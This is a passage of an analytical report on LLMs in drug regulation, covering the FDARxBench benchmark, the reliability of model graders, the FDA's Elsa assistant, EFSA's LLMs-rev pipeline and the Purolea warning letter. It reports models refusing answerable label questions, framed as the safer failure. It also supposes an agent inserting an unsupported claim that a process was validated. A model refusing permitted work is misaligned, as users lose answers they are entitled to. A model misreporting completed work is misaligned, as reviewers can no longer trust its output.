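### Drug labels

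Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assess a generic drug by comparing it with the approved original, which involves searching long labels for specific facts. In March 2026, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues published *FDARxBench*, a benchmark for this work developed with FDA assessors. It tests general-purpose models, not Elsa, the agency's internal assistant.

GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, wrote most of the questions and reference answers from sections of 700 drug labels. FDA assessors commented on the first 50 questions, and the team turned their comments into instructions for a model that filtered the rest. The set has 17,223 questions.

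The team reports "strong agreement" between this filter and the experts, with a precision of 0.968 and an F1 of 0.800, based on one FDA assessor's judgments of 50 questions. These figures imply that the assessor considered 44 of the questions relevant, and that the filter kept 30 of those and one of the six irrelevant ones. That gives a kappa of only 0.27, and keeping all 50 questions would have given a higher F1, 0.94. If these were the same 50 questions that shaped the instructions, the kappa probably overstates the agreement.

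The filter is still useful for building a benchmark, since it removed five of the six irrelevant questions and a model can easily write more good ones. A grader this strict would create much more work as a checkpoint on answers, because people would have to read all the good answers it rejected.

Experience at the drug company Roche suggests that experts should review the questions as well as the answers. *RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) describes an assistant for questions about pharmaceutical regulations, tested on 967 question-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote. Two compliance officers rated a random 15% of the pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The answers averaged 3.87, but the questions averaged only 2.89 for relevance to real compliance work. Agreement between the officers (kappa) was 0.72 for the answers and 0.57 for the questions.

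### Which label questions models fail

Xiong and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on questions that require one section of a drug label to answer and questions that require two. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| What the model received | One-section questions | Two-section questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 22% | 34% |
| The whole label | 53% | 40% |
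| Only the relevant passages | 79% | 74% |

The models had much more trouble finding the right passages than using them. When given the whole label, no model scored above 56% on one-section questions or 47% on two-section ones. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on two-section questions with the label than without it.

Some of the two-section questions are odd, which makes their scores harder to interpret. One asks for the peak blood level after a 10 mg dose of an oral stimulant "compared to the available strength of the oral solution". The reference answer puts a blood concentration next to a product strength, two figures an assessor would have little reason to compare. Going by the published rates, the team's quality filter passed six of the 20 such questions checked, and people approved only two of those six.

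The benchmark also has 3,935 questions that the label cannot answer. The team made them by inserting a medical term that is not in the label, for example asking how to monitor a heart-failure marker in patients taking an unrelated drug. The leading models declined about 99% of these, but they also declined many questions that the label does answer. Their F1 scores for declining, 0.70 to 0.75, imply that 40–46% of their refusals were mistaken. If they were tested on the full set of questions, they declined roughly a fifth to a quarter of the answerable ones.

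This kind of failure is safer for an assessor because a refusal prompts them to check the label, whereas a wrong dose looks like any other answer. But the 99% may not hold in real work, where a label often answers only part of a question. For instance, it might give a dose for adults with liver disease but not for children with it. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their unanswerable questions do not cover such cases.

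All the accuracy scores also depend on GPT-5.1, which compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it correct, incorrect or not attempted, without seeing the drug label. Three people with backgrounds in computer science and biomedical data science checked some of its marks. The published rates imply that, of 19 one-section answers, GPT-5.1 accepted eight of the 12 that people accepted and none that they rejected. Of 15 two-section answers, it accepted four of the seven that people accepted and one that they rejected.

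The models' true accuracy is therefore probably higher than the table shows, but it is hard to say by how much. The grader can't have missed a third of correct answers on every type of question, because the 79% for one-section questions with the relevant passages would then correspond to a true accuracy above 100%. The scores also don't cover models released since March 2026, so they are better evidence of which questions are difficult than of what current models can do.

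### How often people check the graders

Many studies rely on a model grader with less evidence than this. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 health care studies that used one. Thirteen used no human experts in validation, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only 13 of the 49 tested for any bias, such as favoring longer answers, and none tested whether the grader could tell a minor error from a life-threatening one.

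The studies that do report agreement show better results. Li, Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies and found a median agreement rate of 83% across the 13 they compared, and a median kappa of 0.78 across ten. These may be the more careful studies, or those with results worth reporting, so the medians probably overstate agreement for graders as a whole. The medians also depend on how agreement is defined. In one study, a grader matched at least one expert on 83% of items but the majority of experts on only 51%.

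Later results have also varied. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared a model grader with medical experts and found a kappa of 0.649, after excluding one expert whose scores were inconsistent with the others'. It concludes that the grader is not equivalent to expert judgment.

### When a grader can replace a person

The best recent evidence for model graders comes from *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). Its grader applied detailed criteria to a model's answers on 159 clinical cases, making 1,296 judgments. The grader's kappa against the majority of three physicians was 0.861. The physicians averaged 0.810 when the study compared each of them with the other two, using a fourth to settle disagreements. These results suggest that a grader with precise criteria can apply them about as well as a physician,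 but they don't prove that the grader was better, because the two comparisons use different reference standards.

Physicians are also an uncertain standard. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese health benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items (kappa 0.512). It is unreasonable for a team that would otherwise rely on one physician's opinion to reject a grader for disagreeing with that physician on a quarter of items.

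Consistency is a weaker argument for using a model as the grader. A model may score the same answer more consistently than a tired person, but it can also be consistently wrong. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, gave models 84 false health claims, each with the study it misrepresented. With the whole study and detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict on every claim in all three runs, yet it called only 45% of the claims incorrect. The best result with evidence was 77%, from Qwen3-32B.

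All three models did better without the study, calling 77–85% of the claims incorrect. They may have remembered published fact-checks of the same claims. They may also have mistaken overlap between a claim and its source for support, which would help explain why graders struggle with factual consistency. The test contained no true claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Replacing a short prompt with a detailed one also raised the share of claims that GPT-5 called incorrect from 33% to 75%.

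The choice of grader can matter just as much. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared leading models with physicians on five tasks. On a set of emergency room cases, Claude matched physicians' scores 91% of the time, while physicians matched one another's 88% of the time. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 matched physicians' scores 28–30% of the time, while Gemini did so 68% of the time. No model reached the physicians' level of agreement on all five tasks, so a team can't pick a grader by its reputation or its results on another task.

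The most serious objection to using a model as a grader is that it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the answering model, which Li, Akhtar and colleagues call "shared ignorance". If both models learned an outdated dose from similar training data, the grader will pass the answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Physicians who score the same answers could catch the error, but only if the sample includes that dose. Giving the grader the source passage helps because it no longer has to rely on what it learned in training, though Feldman and colleagues' grader had the passage and still did badly on factual consistency.

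Using several graders helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If each of three graders is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time (3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³). Li, Akhtar and colleagues estimate about 11% for three models from the same family, assuming a correlation of 0.6 between their errors. They recommend choosing graders from a different family than the answering model. In their review, 36 of the 49 studies used a GPT model as a grader.

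A team can check whether a grader suits its own task. *AI Consilium* recommends validating graders against physicians separately for each criterion. Feldman and colleagues' results support this, since agreement on factual consistency was near zero even though the overall kappas were 0.42 and 0.55. *JHealthBench-L* offers a good procedure for choosing a grader. The team fixed its selection rule in advance, compared nine candidates with the physicians' agreed scores, and excluded any candidate that gave the same score on fewer than 90% of items across three runs.

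The sample also needs enough wrong answers. If 100 answers include ten with factual errors and a grader catches eight, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Adding answers with known errors, from trivial to dangerous, would give a more precise estimate without people having to read thousands of ordinary answers. Until a grader passes such a test, a person has to check the facts in any answer that someone will act on, including those the grader has approved.

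## Regulators' own assistants: the FDA's Elsa and a European food safety pipeline

At the FDA, the employee who asks an AI a question is usually the one who checks the answer. Since June 2025, all staff have had access to Elsa, an internal assistant that runs on a commercial language model. They use it on companies' confidential drug applications as well as public documents. Outsiders know little about how well the checking works. Researchers at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks from chemicals in food, have built a much narrower tool. They published its code and prompts and require toxicologists to review everything it extracts.

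### What Elsa does

Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA policy official, told PharmaVoice that Elsa grew out of CDER GPT, a program at the FDA's drug center. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) lists the tasks Elsa was meant to support at launch, including summarizing side effect reports, comparing drug labels, reviewing clinical trial plans and identifying which sites to inspect first.

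Staff originally had to upload the documents they wanted Elsa to read. On May 6, 2026, the FDA launched Elsa 4.0, which can also search the web, draw charts, generate documents and run custom agents that staff set up for particular tasks. The same day, the agency announced that it had merged more than 40 data sources into a platform called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data) and had begun connecting it to Elsa.

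This makes the user's check harder. Someone who uploads 13 safety reports knows that the answer should draw on all 13. If Elsa searches HALO instead and uses only 12 of them, the user has no easy way to tell that one is missing. Fakhouri describes a typical request as one for the history of a company's submissions. That history can span years, so a missing document would be particularly hard to notice.

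The FDA also switched Elsa's underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. Staff accounts from 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how often Elsa makes mistakes now, though the way people check its output seems to have changed less.

It is less clear who is in charge of the program. By July 2026, Walsh had left, as had acting chief information officer Sridhar Mantha and Commissioner Marty Makary, who had promoted Elsa. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that the governance of agency-wide AI was unclear and that each division might go back to running its own tools. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner at the time, said AI remained a top priority. On December 1, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that the agency's leadership had changed again and that some analysts expect no permanent commissioner during the rest of President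 Trump's term. The FDA (2026) still presents the technology as a help to employees on a web page updated on November 16, though it now calls AI "super intelligence", as an executive order requires.

### The user as reviewer

*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that Elsa's on-screen notices describe it as an assistive tool and not a "decision maker". Human experts must make all regulatory decisions, including those on enforcement, and users should verify Elsa's responses. *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (Hogan Lovells, 2026) reports that officials at a May 2026 conference said AI was not making regulatory decisions and described their approach as "human in the lead", but would not rule out AI decisions in the future.

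The notices reserve final decisions for people, but AI can still influence those decisions. Turow (2026) writes in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* that the FDA uses AI to find low-risk facilities for one-day inspections. Officials also acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about drug advertising, although the agency had said publicly that it did not use AI for enforcement communications. A factory that AI wrongly lists as low-risk could get a shorter inspection than it needs, and people may never recheck it, just as they may never recheck a study that a model wrongly excludes from a review.

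Walsh has argued that errors are unlikely to leave the agency because several people review each piece of work. RAPS's *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate* (2025) quotes Walsh as saying that "a lot of eyes" would see anything the FDA publishes. But a supervisor usually sees the finished memo, not the search behind it. The supervisor might question an odd conclusion but would have to repeat the search to find out that a study was missing.

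RAPS reported that the FDA set up training sessions when it launched Elsa. Soon afterwards Anthony Lee, who heads a union chapter covering 9,000 FDA workers, told Law360 that many employees had started training only the week before. The union still did not know whether staff would have to use the tool or what would guard against bias.

The FDA now states that its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Taken literally, this would be a stricter check than any in the cases so far, and it is hard to see how a reviewer could do it for a search across more than 40 sources. Mantha said the software connecting the model to the data keeps an audit trail. The trail can show which documents the model retrieved, but not whether anyone opened them.

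Chew and Hauke (2026), in *FDA's HALO Platform And Elsa 4.0*, note that the FDA had not published details of its audit logs by late May 2026. It was also unknown how the agency validates custom agents or keeps records of their output. Chew and Hauke advise drug companies, and most of the harms they describe are hypothetical. But it is reasonable for them to ask the FDA to preserve both the AI output and the reviewer's reasons for relying on it, since courts judge an agency's decision on its record. Without such a rule, an approval can appear with no recorded decision behind it, as happened in one PARIS run.

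Human review can also exempt a tool from other safeguards. US federal policy requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continued monitoring for "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, listed nearly 450 AI uses for 2025. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found that only two were high-impact, neither of them at the FDA.

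HHS exempted two child welfare tools on the grounds that their outputs were not a principal basis for decisions. The same argument could cover Elsa, and it would be fair if reviewers reach their own conclusions. If they mostly accept its outputs, the FDA would be skipping the tests because of human review that does little.

### Invented studies and genuine citations

CNN spoke to six current and former FDA employees about Elsa for a July 2025 report. Three said it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One employee said staff cannot trust any answer they don't have time to check. Futurism quotes another, who complained of wasting "a lot of extra time" on staying vigilant. Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* reports that three of the six had found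 Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes.

These accounts show that the errors occurred, but not how often. Favorable accounts are just as hard to generalize from. One reviewer told Al-Faruque about using Elsa to answer questions about test reports and compare the reports with technical standards. The reviewer had uploaded the documents, checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes.

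The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that Walsh acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa with other language models. In June 2025, Walsh had said that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when working on documents because the system forces it to cite them. Walsh later clarified that this applied only when Elsa used document libraries, and that without them it could hallucinate like any other model.

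The FDA has also described its December 2025 platform for AI agents as optional and subject to human oversight (Holland & Knight, 2025). Optional use helps employees who distrust the tools, but not those who trust them too much. Elsa may also become hard to avoid, since Walsh expected it to become the main way to access the FDA's systems and data. In April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools.

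Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent a study, but the model can still misread a document, rely on an outdated version or overlook the relevant passage. The models tested on FDARxBench often made such mistakes even when given the whole drug label.

The remaining errors are probably harder to spot. A reviewer can expose an invented study by searching for its title, but has to read the relevant part of a real study to find out that the answer misstates it.

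The FDA would need to measure errors after human review as well as before it, as an invented example shows. A model without retrieval gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000, and reviewers catch 80 because the citations lead nowhere. With retrieval, it gives only 30 wrong answers, but reviewers catch just 10. Either way, 20 errors remain. Reviewers would also go from finding an error in every 12 or 13 answers to finding one in every 100, which could make them check less carefully.

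An answer can also mislead when every citation is accurate. Steven Musser, a senior FDA food scientist, told the May 2026 conference that AI tools do not judge the quality of evidence. A tool might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without assessing how good the studies were. If the 100 papers share a flaw that the three avoided, a reviewer who only checks the citations will approve the wrong conclusion. Newer models can comment on study design if the reviewer knows enough to ask, so the problem may lie partly in how staff phrase their questions.

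### Claims of time saved

The best-known claim about Elsa's speed is an anecdote. When Makary announced the tool, he quoted a reviewer who said that work that had taken two to three days now took six minutes. Assuming eight-hour days, that is 160 to 240 times faster. Makary did not say what the task was or whether the six minutes included checking the result. If checking took another half hour, the work would be 27 to 40 times faster, still a very large gain for that one task.

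Officials said that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for reviews, which is a more useful figure for the work as a whole. If Elsa did all of that gathering instantly and without errors, a reviewer could do at most twice as much work. The gain will be smaller in practice because someone has to check what Elsa gathered.

Other official figures are hard to interpret. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*, reports that the FDA handles public requests for its records "85% more efficiently" with AI. This could mean that staff complete 85% more requests per hour, which would cut the time per request by 46%, or that each request takes 85% less time, which would let staff complete almost seven times as many per hour.

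The FDA also reports 98% accuracy for AI-assisted redaction, which removes trade secrets from documents before release. A missed redaction can expose a company's secret, while an unnecessary one only withholds something the public could have seen. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors were of each kind, whether it was calculated over words, passages or whole documents, or whether people corrected the output before the FDA measured it.

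None of these figures comes from a side-by-side comparison like Gartlehner and colleagues' extraction study. The FDA has an internal system for such tests, REN Bench, which compares model outputs with the agency's own data. Published results from REN Bench would be much more informative than the anecdote.

### Staff shortages and the time to check

The employee who called Elsa unreliable without double-checking was describing a check that takes time. FDA staff may have little to spare. HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them in May. In November 2026, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency was still recovering from the previous year's departures. Nathan Downing, a lawyer who works with regulated companies, told Bilodeau that the shortages were unlikely to end soon.

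The FDA also works to deadlines, usually about ten months from filing for a standard new drug application and six for a priority one. When time is short, the check is likely to suffer first, because reviewers have to explain a missed deadline but may never have to explain a check that was too brief.

A small loss of staff can eliminate the time reviewers have for checking AI output. Suppose ten reviewers each work 40 hours a week, and their applications take 360 of those 400 hours, which leaves 40 for checking. If one reviewer leaves, the team shrinks by only 10%, but the other nine need all 360 of their hours for applications.

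Elsa could make up for the lost hours. If half of the 360 hours is spent gathering information and Elsa cuts that half by a third, the team saves 60 hours, more than it lost. But managers would have to set those hours aside for checking. If they give the team more applications instead, the team will work faster but still have no time to check.

Athni warns that reviewers who rely on AI summaries may, over time, lose the skill to judge the original evidence and notice errors. There is little evidence yet on whether this is happening at the FDA. If it does happen, filling the vacancies would not be enough, because new employees would be learning the work with Elsa from the start.

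### The European pipeline

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) closed between 586 and 741 risk assessment questions a year from 2018 to 2023. Its toxicologists have started to group chemicals by mechanism of action, the way a substance causes harm in the body, for example by damaging the parts of a cell that produce energy. *Automated extraction of toxicological mechanism of action from PubMed literature* (July 2026), by Molle, Saenen and colleagues at EFSA and Hasselt University in Belgium, describes LLMs-rev, a pipeline that collects evidence for this grouping. The paper is not an official EFSA publication.

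LLMs-rev searches PubMed for each chemical's name or registry number. GPT-4o, now an old model, reads every title and abstract and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the paper might describe how the chemical causes harm. It then reads the full text of the relevant open-access papers and copies out the passages about the mechanism. The prompt includes an instruction to return only exact quotations. In early tests without that instruction, the model tended to invent or summarize text when it should have returned nothing.

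For 121 chemicals, the pipeline retrieved about 424,000 papers and flagged 30,250 as relevant. It copied 48,475 quotations from 4,500 papers. It copied none from the other flagged papers, probably in most cases because the full text was not freely available. For 48 of the chemicals, it found no quotations. Users with the right licenses can add papers, but this test did not include any such papers.

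Toxicologists have to review every quotation before they draw a conclusion about a mechanism. This check comes earlier than a final review because the model never writes the conclusion. For complex mechanisms, the quotations were not enough, and the toxicologists had to go back to the papers and their figures.

The paper gives no accuracy figure for screening or extraction. For a few chemicals, toxicologists compared the output with their own searches and found that it supported their classifications. Molle and colleagues call formal validation "an essential next step" before wider use in regulation. They refer readers to a companion report by Kremer and colleagues for the comparison with manual screening.

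The team's prompt tuning doesn't fill this gap. For screening, they revised the prompt until the list of included papers for some test chemicals contained no misleading ones. Reading the included papers can reveal wrong inclusions, but not relevant papers that the model rejected. For extraction, they revised the prompt until its quotations matched an earlier manual study. A test on chemicals not used in the tuning would show whether the match holds elsewhere.

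### Real quotations about the wrong metal

The paper prints part of the output for sodium dichromate, a chromium compound, so readers can check it for errors. One source is a study of zebrafish exposed to chromium, cobalt or nickel. Six of the 21 quotations from it are only about cobalt or nickel. The prompts also specified effects in humans, mammals or birds, so the model should have returned nothing from a study of fish.

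Molle and colleagues acknowledge that the model can return quotations about other substances in the same paper, and leave the toxicologists to remove them. That is easy when the quotation names nickel. But some of the zebrafish quotations describe damage to tissues or genes without naming a metal, so a reviewer would have to open the paper to find out which one caused it.

A quotation about the right substance can also mislead when read alone. For example, one quotation from a mouse study states that a proposed US limit for chromium in tap water is based on the assumption that chromium causes cancer through mutations. A reader could mistake this for evidence of that mechanism, which another quotation from the same study rejects. The published sample keeps each paper's quotations together, which makes this mistake less likely.

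The published speed does not include the time for human review. The pipeline processed more than 8,000 papers an hour, while a person can screen 100–120. At 110 an hour, one person would need about 3,900 hours to screen all the papers, compared with about 60 hours for the pipeline. But reading 48,475 quotations at 30 seconds each would take a person about 400 hours. LLMs-rev would still save about 90% of the human time, provided that toxicologists can judge most quotations without opening the papers. The 12,888 quotations on carbon tetrachloride alone would take 107 hours, and a reviewer might start skimming in that time.

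### What outsiders can verify

| | Elsa | LLMs-rev |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude at first, later Gemini | GPT-4o |
| Instructions | Setup of custom agents not public as of May 2026 | Prompts and code published |
| Documents | Mostly confidential | Public papers in PubMed |
| Accuracy | Official claims, such as 98% for redaction | No figure, but a sample of the output |
| Human check | FDA statement that experts verify everything | Mandatory review of every quotation |
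| Evidence of the check | Audit trail that outsiders cannot see | No hours or rejection counts in the paper |

An outside toxicologist could test LLMs-rev on a small case such as sodium dichromate. The system found 118 papers for that chemical, but only seven of the relevant ones were available in full, so one person could read all seven and look for missed or misleading passages. The result might differ somewhat with a newer model. Nobody outside the FDA can run the same test on Elsa. Public inventories help little, since FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* describes many blank fields and only one entry that gives the location of its privacy assessment.

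The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FDA, which has to protect companies' trade secrets and runs Elsa for the whole agency. EFSA's researchers had one task and used public papers. Despite their project's openness, it is still not known how accurate LLMs-rev is or how carefully toxicologists read thousands of quotations.

The FDA could still publish error rates without exposing any company's confidential data. It could have staff use Elsa to answer questions about public drug labels, plant some known errors in the answers, and report how many of these errors the staff caught and how long they took. This would test the human check as well as the model.

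## The Purolea warning letter: unreviewed answers about manufacturing rules

Companies that the FDA regulates also ask AI what the rules require. On April 2, 2026, the agency sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan, that had not checked the AI's answers. The law firm DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improperly relying on AI to meet its manufacturing duties. Earlier letters had mentioned AI in other ways, and NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts this letter as the fourth to mention it.

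### What the investigators found

FDA investigators visited the plant from October 28 to 30, 2025. According to the FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. It had used the agents to create its product specifications (the limits a drug must meet), procedures and master production records (the instructions for making each batch). The investigators also found that the company had distributed drugs without first carrying out process validation. The company replied that it did not know the law required this, because the AI agent's answers had never mentioned it.

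Process validation means showing that a manufacturing process reliably makes the intended product. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2016) traces its principles to a 1987 FDA guideline, which asked for documented evidence that a process will consistently meet its specifications. Testing a few finished products cannot provide that evidence. Suppose a company fills 1,000 tubes of skin cream from the bottom of a tank, and the active ingredient slowly sinks. The first tubes contain too much of it and the last ones too little, but a tester who takes five tubes from the middle of the run finds nothing wrong. To validate the process, the company would sample the beginning, middle and end of several batches, and adjust the mixing until all the results met the specification. It would then keep monitoring the process during routine production.

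### The two rules and what they require of AI output

The letter's AI findings rest on two sections of the US rules on good manufacturing practice. The first, 21 CFR 211.22(c), requires a company's quality control unit to approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity (eCFR, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*). Under US rules, the unit can be one person. The FDA cited this section because Purolea had not reviewed the documents the AI created.

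The other rule, 21 CFR 211.100, covers process controls. A company must have written procedures designed to ensure that its drugs are what it says they are. The appropriate units must draft, review and approve these procedures, and the quality control unit must also review and approve them. Workers must follow the procedures and record each step as they perform it. The FDA cited this rule for the missing validation.

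The letter allows Purolea to use AI if it resumes production, but "any output or recommendations from an AI agent" must then be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit. This goes further than the wording of 211.22(c), because a recommendation can be a chat reply that a certain test is unnecessary, and nobody would file that as a procedure. The FDA likewise says its experts are supposed to verify the output of its own assistant, Elsa. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) noted that the letter does not mean the agency is against AI.

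### Every sentence correct, and a requirement missing

As with extraction tables, checking each entry in a procedure does little to reveal what is missing. Suppose an AI agent writes this short procedure for the skin cream:

1. Test each delivery of every ingredient for identity before using it.
2. Follow the written mixing steps and record each one as you perform it.
3. Test every batch for harmful microorganisms.
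4. Have the quality unit review and approve the batch records before release.

One reviewer checks the procedure's four steps against the regulations, finds them all correct and signs the procedure. Another reviewer starts from a list of what the rules require and checks the draft for each item. The procedure and the list are invented, but the requirements are real. The last requirement comes from eCFR's *Production record review*, and the others come from the rules that the FDA cited or applied in the Purolea case.

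| Requirement | Rule (21 CFR) | Place in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Test ingredients for identity | 211.84(d)(1) | Step 1 |
| Confirm at intervals that suppliers' test results are reliable | 211.84(d)(2) | Missing |
| Validate the process before distributing the drug | 211.100 | Missing |
| Record each production step when performing it | 211.100(b) | Step 2 |
| Test batches for objectionable microorganisms where necessary | 211.165(b) | Step 3 |
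| Review and approve production records before release | 211.192 | Step 4 |

In screening-study terms, the draft has a precision of 100% (four of its four statements are correct) but a recall of 67% (it includes four of the six requirements). The first reviewer measured only precision. Under the letter, a company must make sure that AI-generated documents are "accurate and actually compliant", which requires checking both measures because a document can be entirely accurate without being compliant.

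The checklist has to come from a source other than the agent that wrote the draft. If the same agent writes both, it may leave out the same requirement, and the draft will pass. Copying the list from 211.100 would not be enough either, because that section of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Production and Process Controls* (2001) never uses the word "validation", and its wording had not changed by July 2026. The FDA derives the validation requirement from 211.100 together with 211.110, which covers the sampling and testing of materials during production. A small company could instead start from FDA guidance such as *Process Validation* (2011), which is free, or pay someone who knows the rules. A model could then match the draft to the list, with a person confirming each match and each gap.

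Even a good list can fail if the reviewer checks only whether the text mentions each item. An agent told about the gap could add the sentence "The company validated this process in March", which would fill the empty row in the table even if no one had made a test batch. The reviewer therefore needs to see the test results as well as the sentence.

Human clearance might not have caught the omission at Purolea. A person signing the documents who also did not know about process validation could have read every page carefully and still approved them. The letter's advice to hire a qualified consultant addresses this problem more directly than the signature requirement does.

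The company's explanation is the only evidence of what the agent left out. The published letter does not name the agent or reproduce any of its answers. The company may have asked what a drug maker must do before selling a product and received an incomplete answer. It may have asked only for a mixing procedure, in which case the agent did what it was asked and the company's mistake was treating the result as legal advice. Or the agent may have mentioned validation in a long answer that nobody read in full. A better model would help most in the first case.

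### The plant's other violations

The AI finding takes up three paragraphs of a long letter, and the rest describes much more basic problems at the plant. Investigators saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas. When open, the loading dock door exposed the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. The company released products without testing them for microorganisms, did not adequately test its ingredients, and relied on its suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. It also failed to test for a contaminant, whose name the letter redacts, that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere. The FDA also classed two of the products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, as unapproved new drugs.

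The insects can't be attributed to AI. AI's role in the testing failures is harder to judge, because the letter does not say whether the AI-written procedures omitted the tests or the company ignored procedures that included them. The quality unit also failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release, so the failure to read the AI documents was part of a wider lack of review. The case shows that the FDA will hold a company responsible for AI output it did not check, but it is poor evidence of how much harm such output does at an otherwise well-run plant.

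Purolea committed to stop making and distributing drugs at the facility. The letter does not state the company's reasons, so it does not show that the AI finding led to this decision. Some unexpired products were still on the market, and the FDA asked how the company would verify that they met their specifications. Purolea must notify the agency before resuming production. The FDA also advised it to have a consultant audit the entire operation.

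### The EU's draft rules

The EU may restrict this use of AI more tightly through Annex 22, a planned addition on AI to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, consulted on a draft from July to October 2025 and received about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency first expected a final text by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. The annex was still a draft on November 4, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

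PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* says that companies should not use generative AI or LLMs in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these applications, it accepts only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. In non-critical work, companies may use LLMs if qualified and trained people are responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their purpose.

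Purolea's documents could fall on either side of this line. A specification that sets the wrong limit for a contaminant could injure a patient, which suggests that writing one is critical. But a company could argue that a draft has no direct impact until a qualified person approves it. If drafting these documents counts as critical, the EU would rule out a use that the FDA permits with review. Otherwise, their requirements would be much the same.

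The exclusion may still change. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations* reports that many of those consulted wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use instead of banning a technology. The EMA then held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026, to consider guardrails that could make generative AI acceptable. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the agency's questions to experts, including how much human oversight is still needed once guardrails are in place, and whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient".

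Deleting the exclusion would leave other obstacles. The draft requires companies to test a model on data that its developers did not use in training. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that this conflicts with how LLMs are built, since a drug company does not know what was in the training data.

The draft is more specific about the human reviewer than the FDA's letter is. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process". It must also keep records, and may have to review or test every output. This is a sensible response to automation bias because it requires companies to measure the reviewer's performance. However, for LLMs in non-critical work, the draft says only that its principles "may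 be considered where applicable", so a company could decide not to monitor the people who check its LLM.

Consistent reviewers can also miss the same problem every time. Sachin Bhandari, the compliance consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing incidents. The quality team approved each rating because it looked reasonable on its own. A later review of several months of ratings showed that one site had never received a high rating. The tool had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so the words the tool associated with high risk did not appear. This is one consultant's account, without error counts, but the mechanism is plausible. Neither approving outputs one at a time, as clinicians do with AI-drafted messages to patients, nor using a checklist of legal requirements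 would have revealed the problem, because it was in the distribution of the ratings.

### The cost for small companies

A small company may turn to AI because it cannot afford a quality specialist. If a specialist has to approve everything the AI writes, the company loses much of the saving, and large companies that already employ specialists gain an advantage.

The usual reply to the complaint that the FDA has invented a burden for AI users is that the duty to review is older than the technology. eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* dates these regulations to September 1978, when companies kept their records on paper. A company that wrote its procedures by hand also needed its quality unit to approve them, so AI adds no new legal step. This does not show that small companies can afford the required review.

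AI could still reduce the consulting hours a company needs for compliance. Suppose a company needs 40 procedures and a consultant would take six hours to write each one, or 240 hours in total. If AI writes the drafts, the consultant might spend 20 hours listing the requirements and two hours checking each draft against them, or 100 hours in total. The company would save 140 hours and still have a qualified person review every document. It would save less if the drafts were poor enough to need rewriting.

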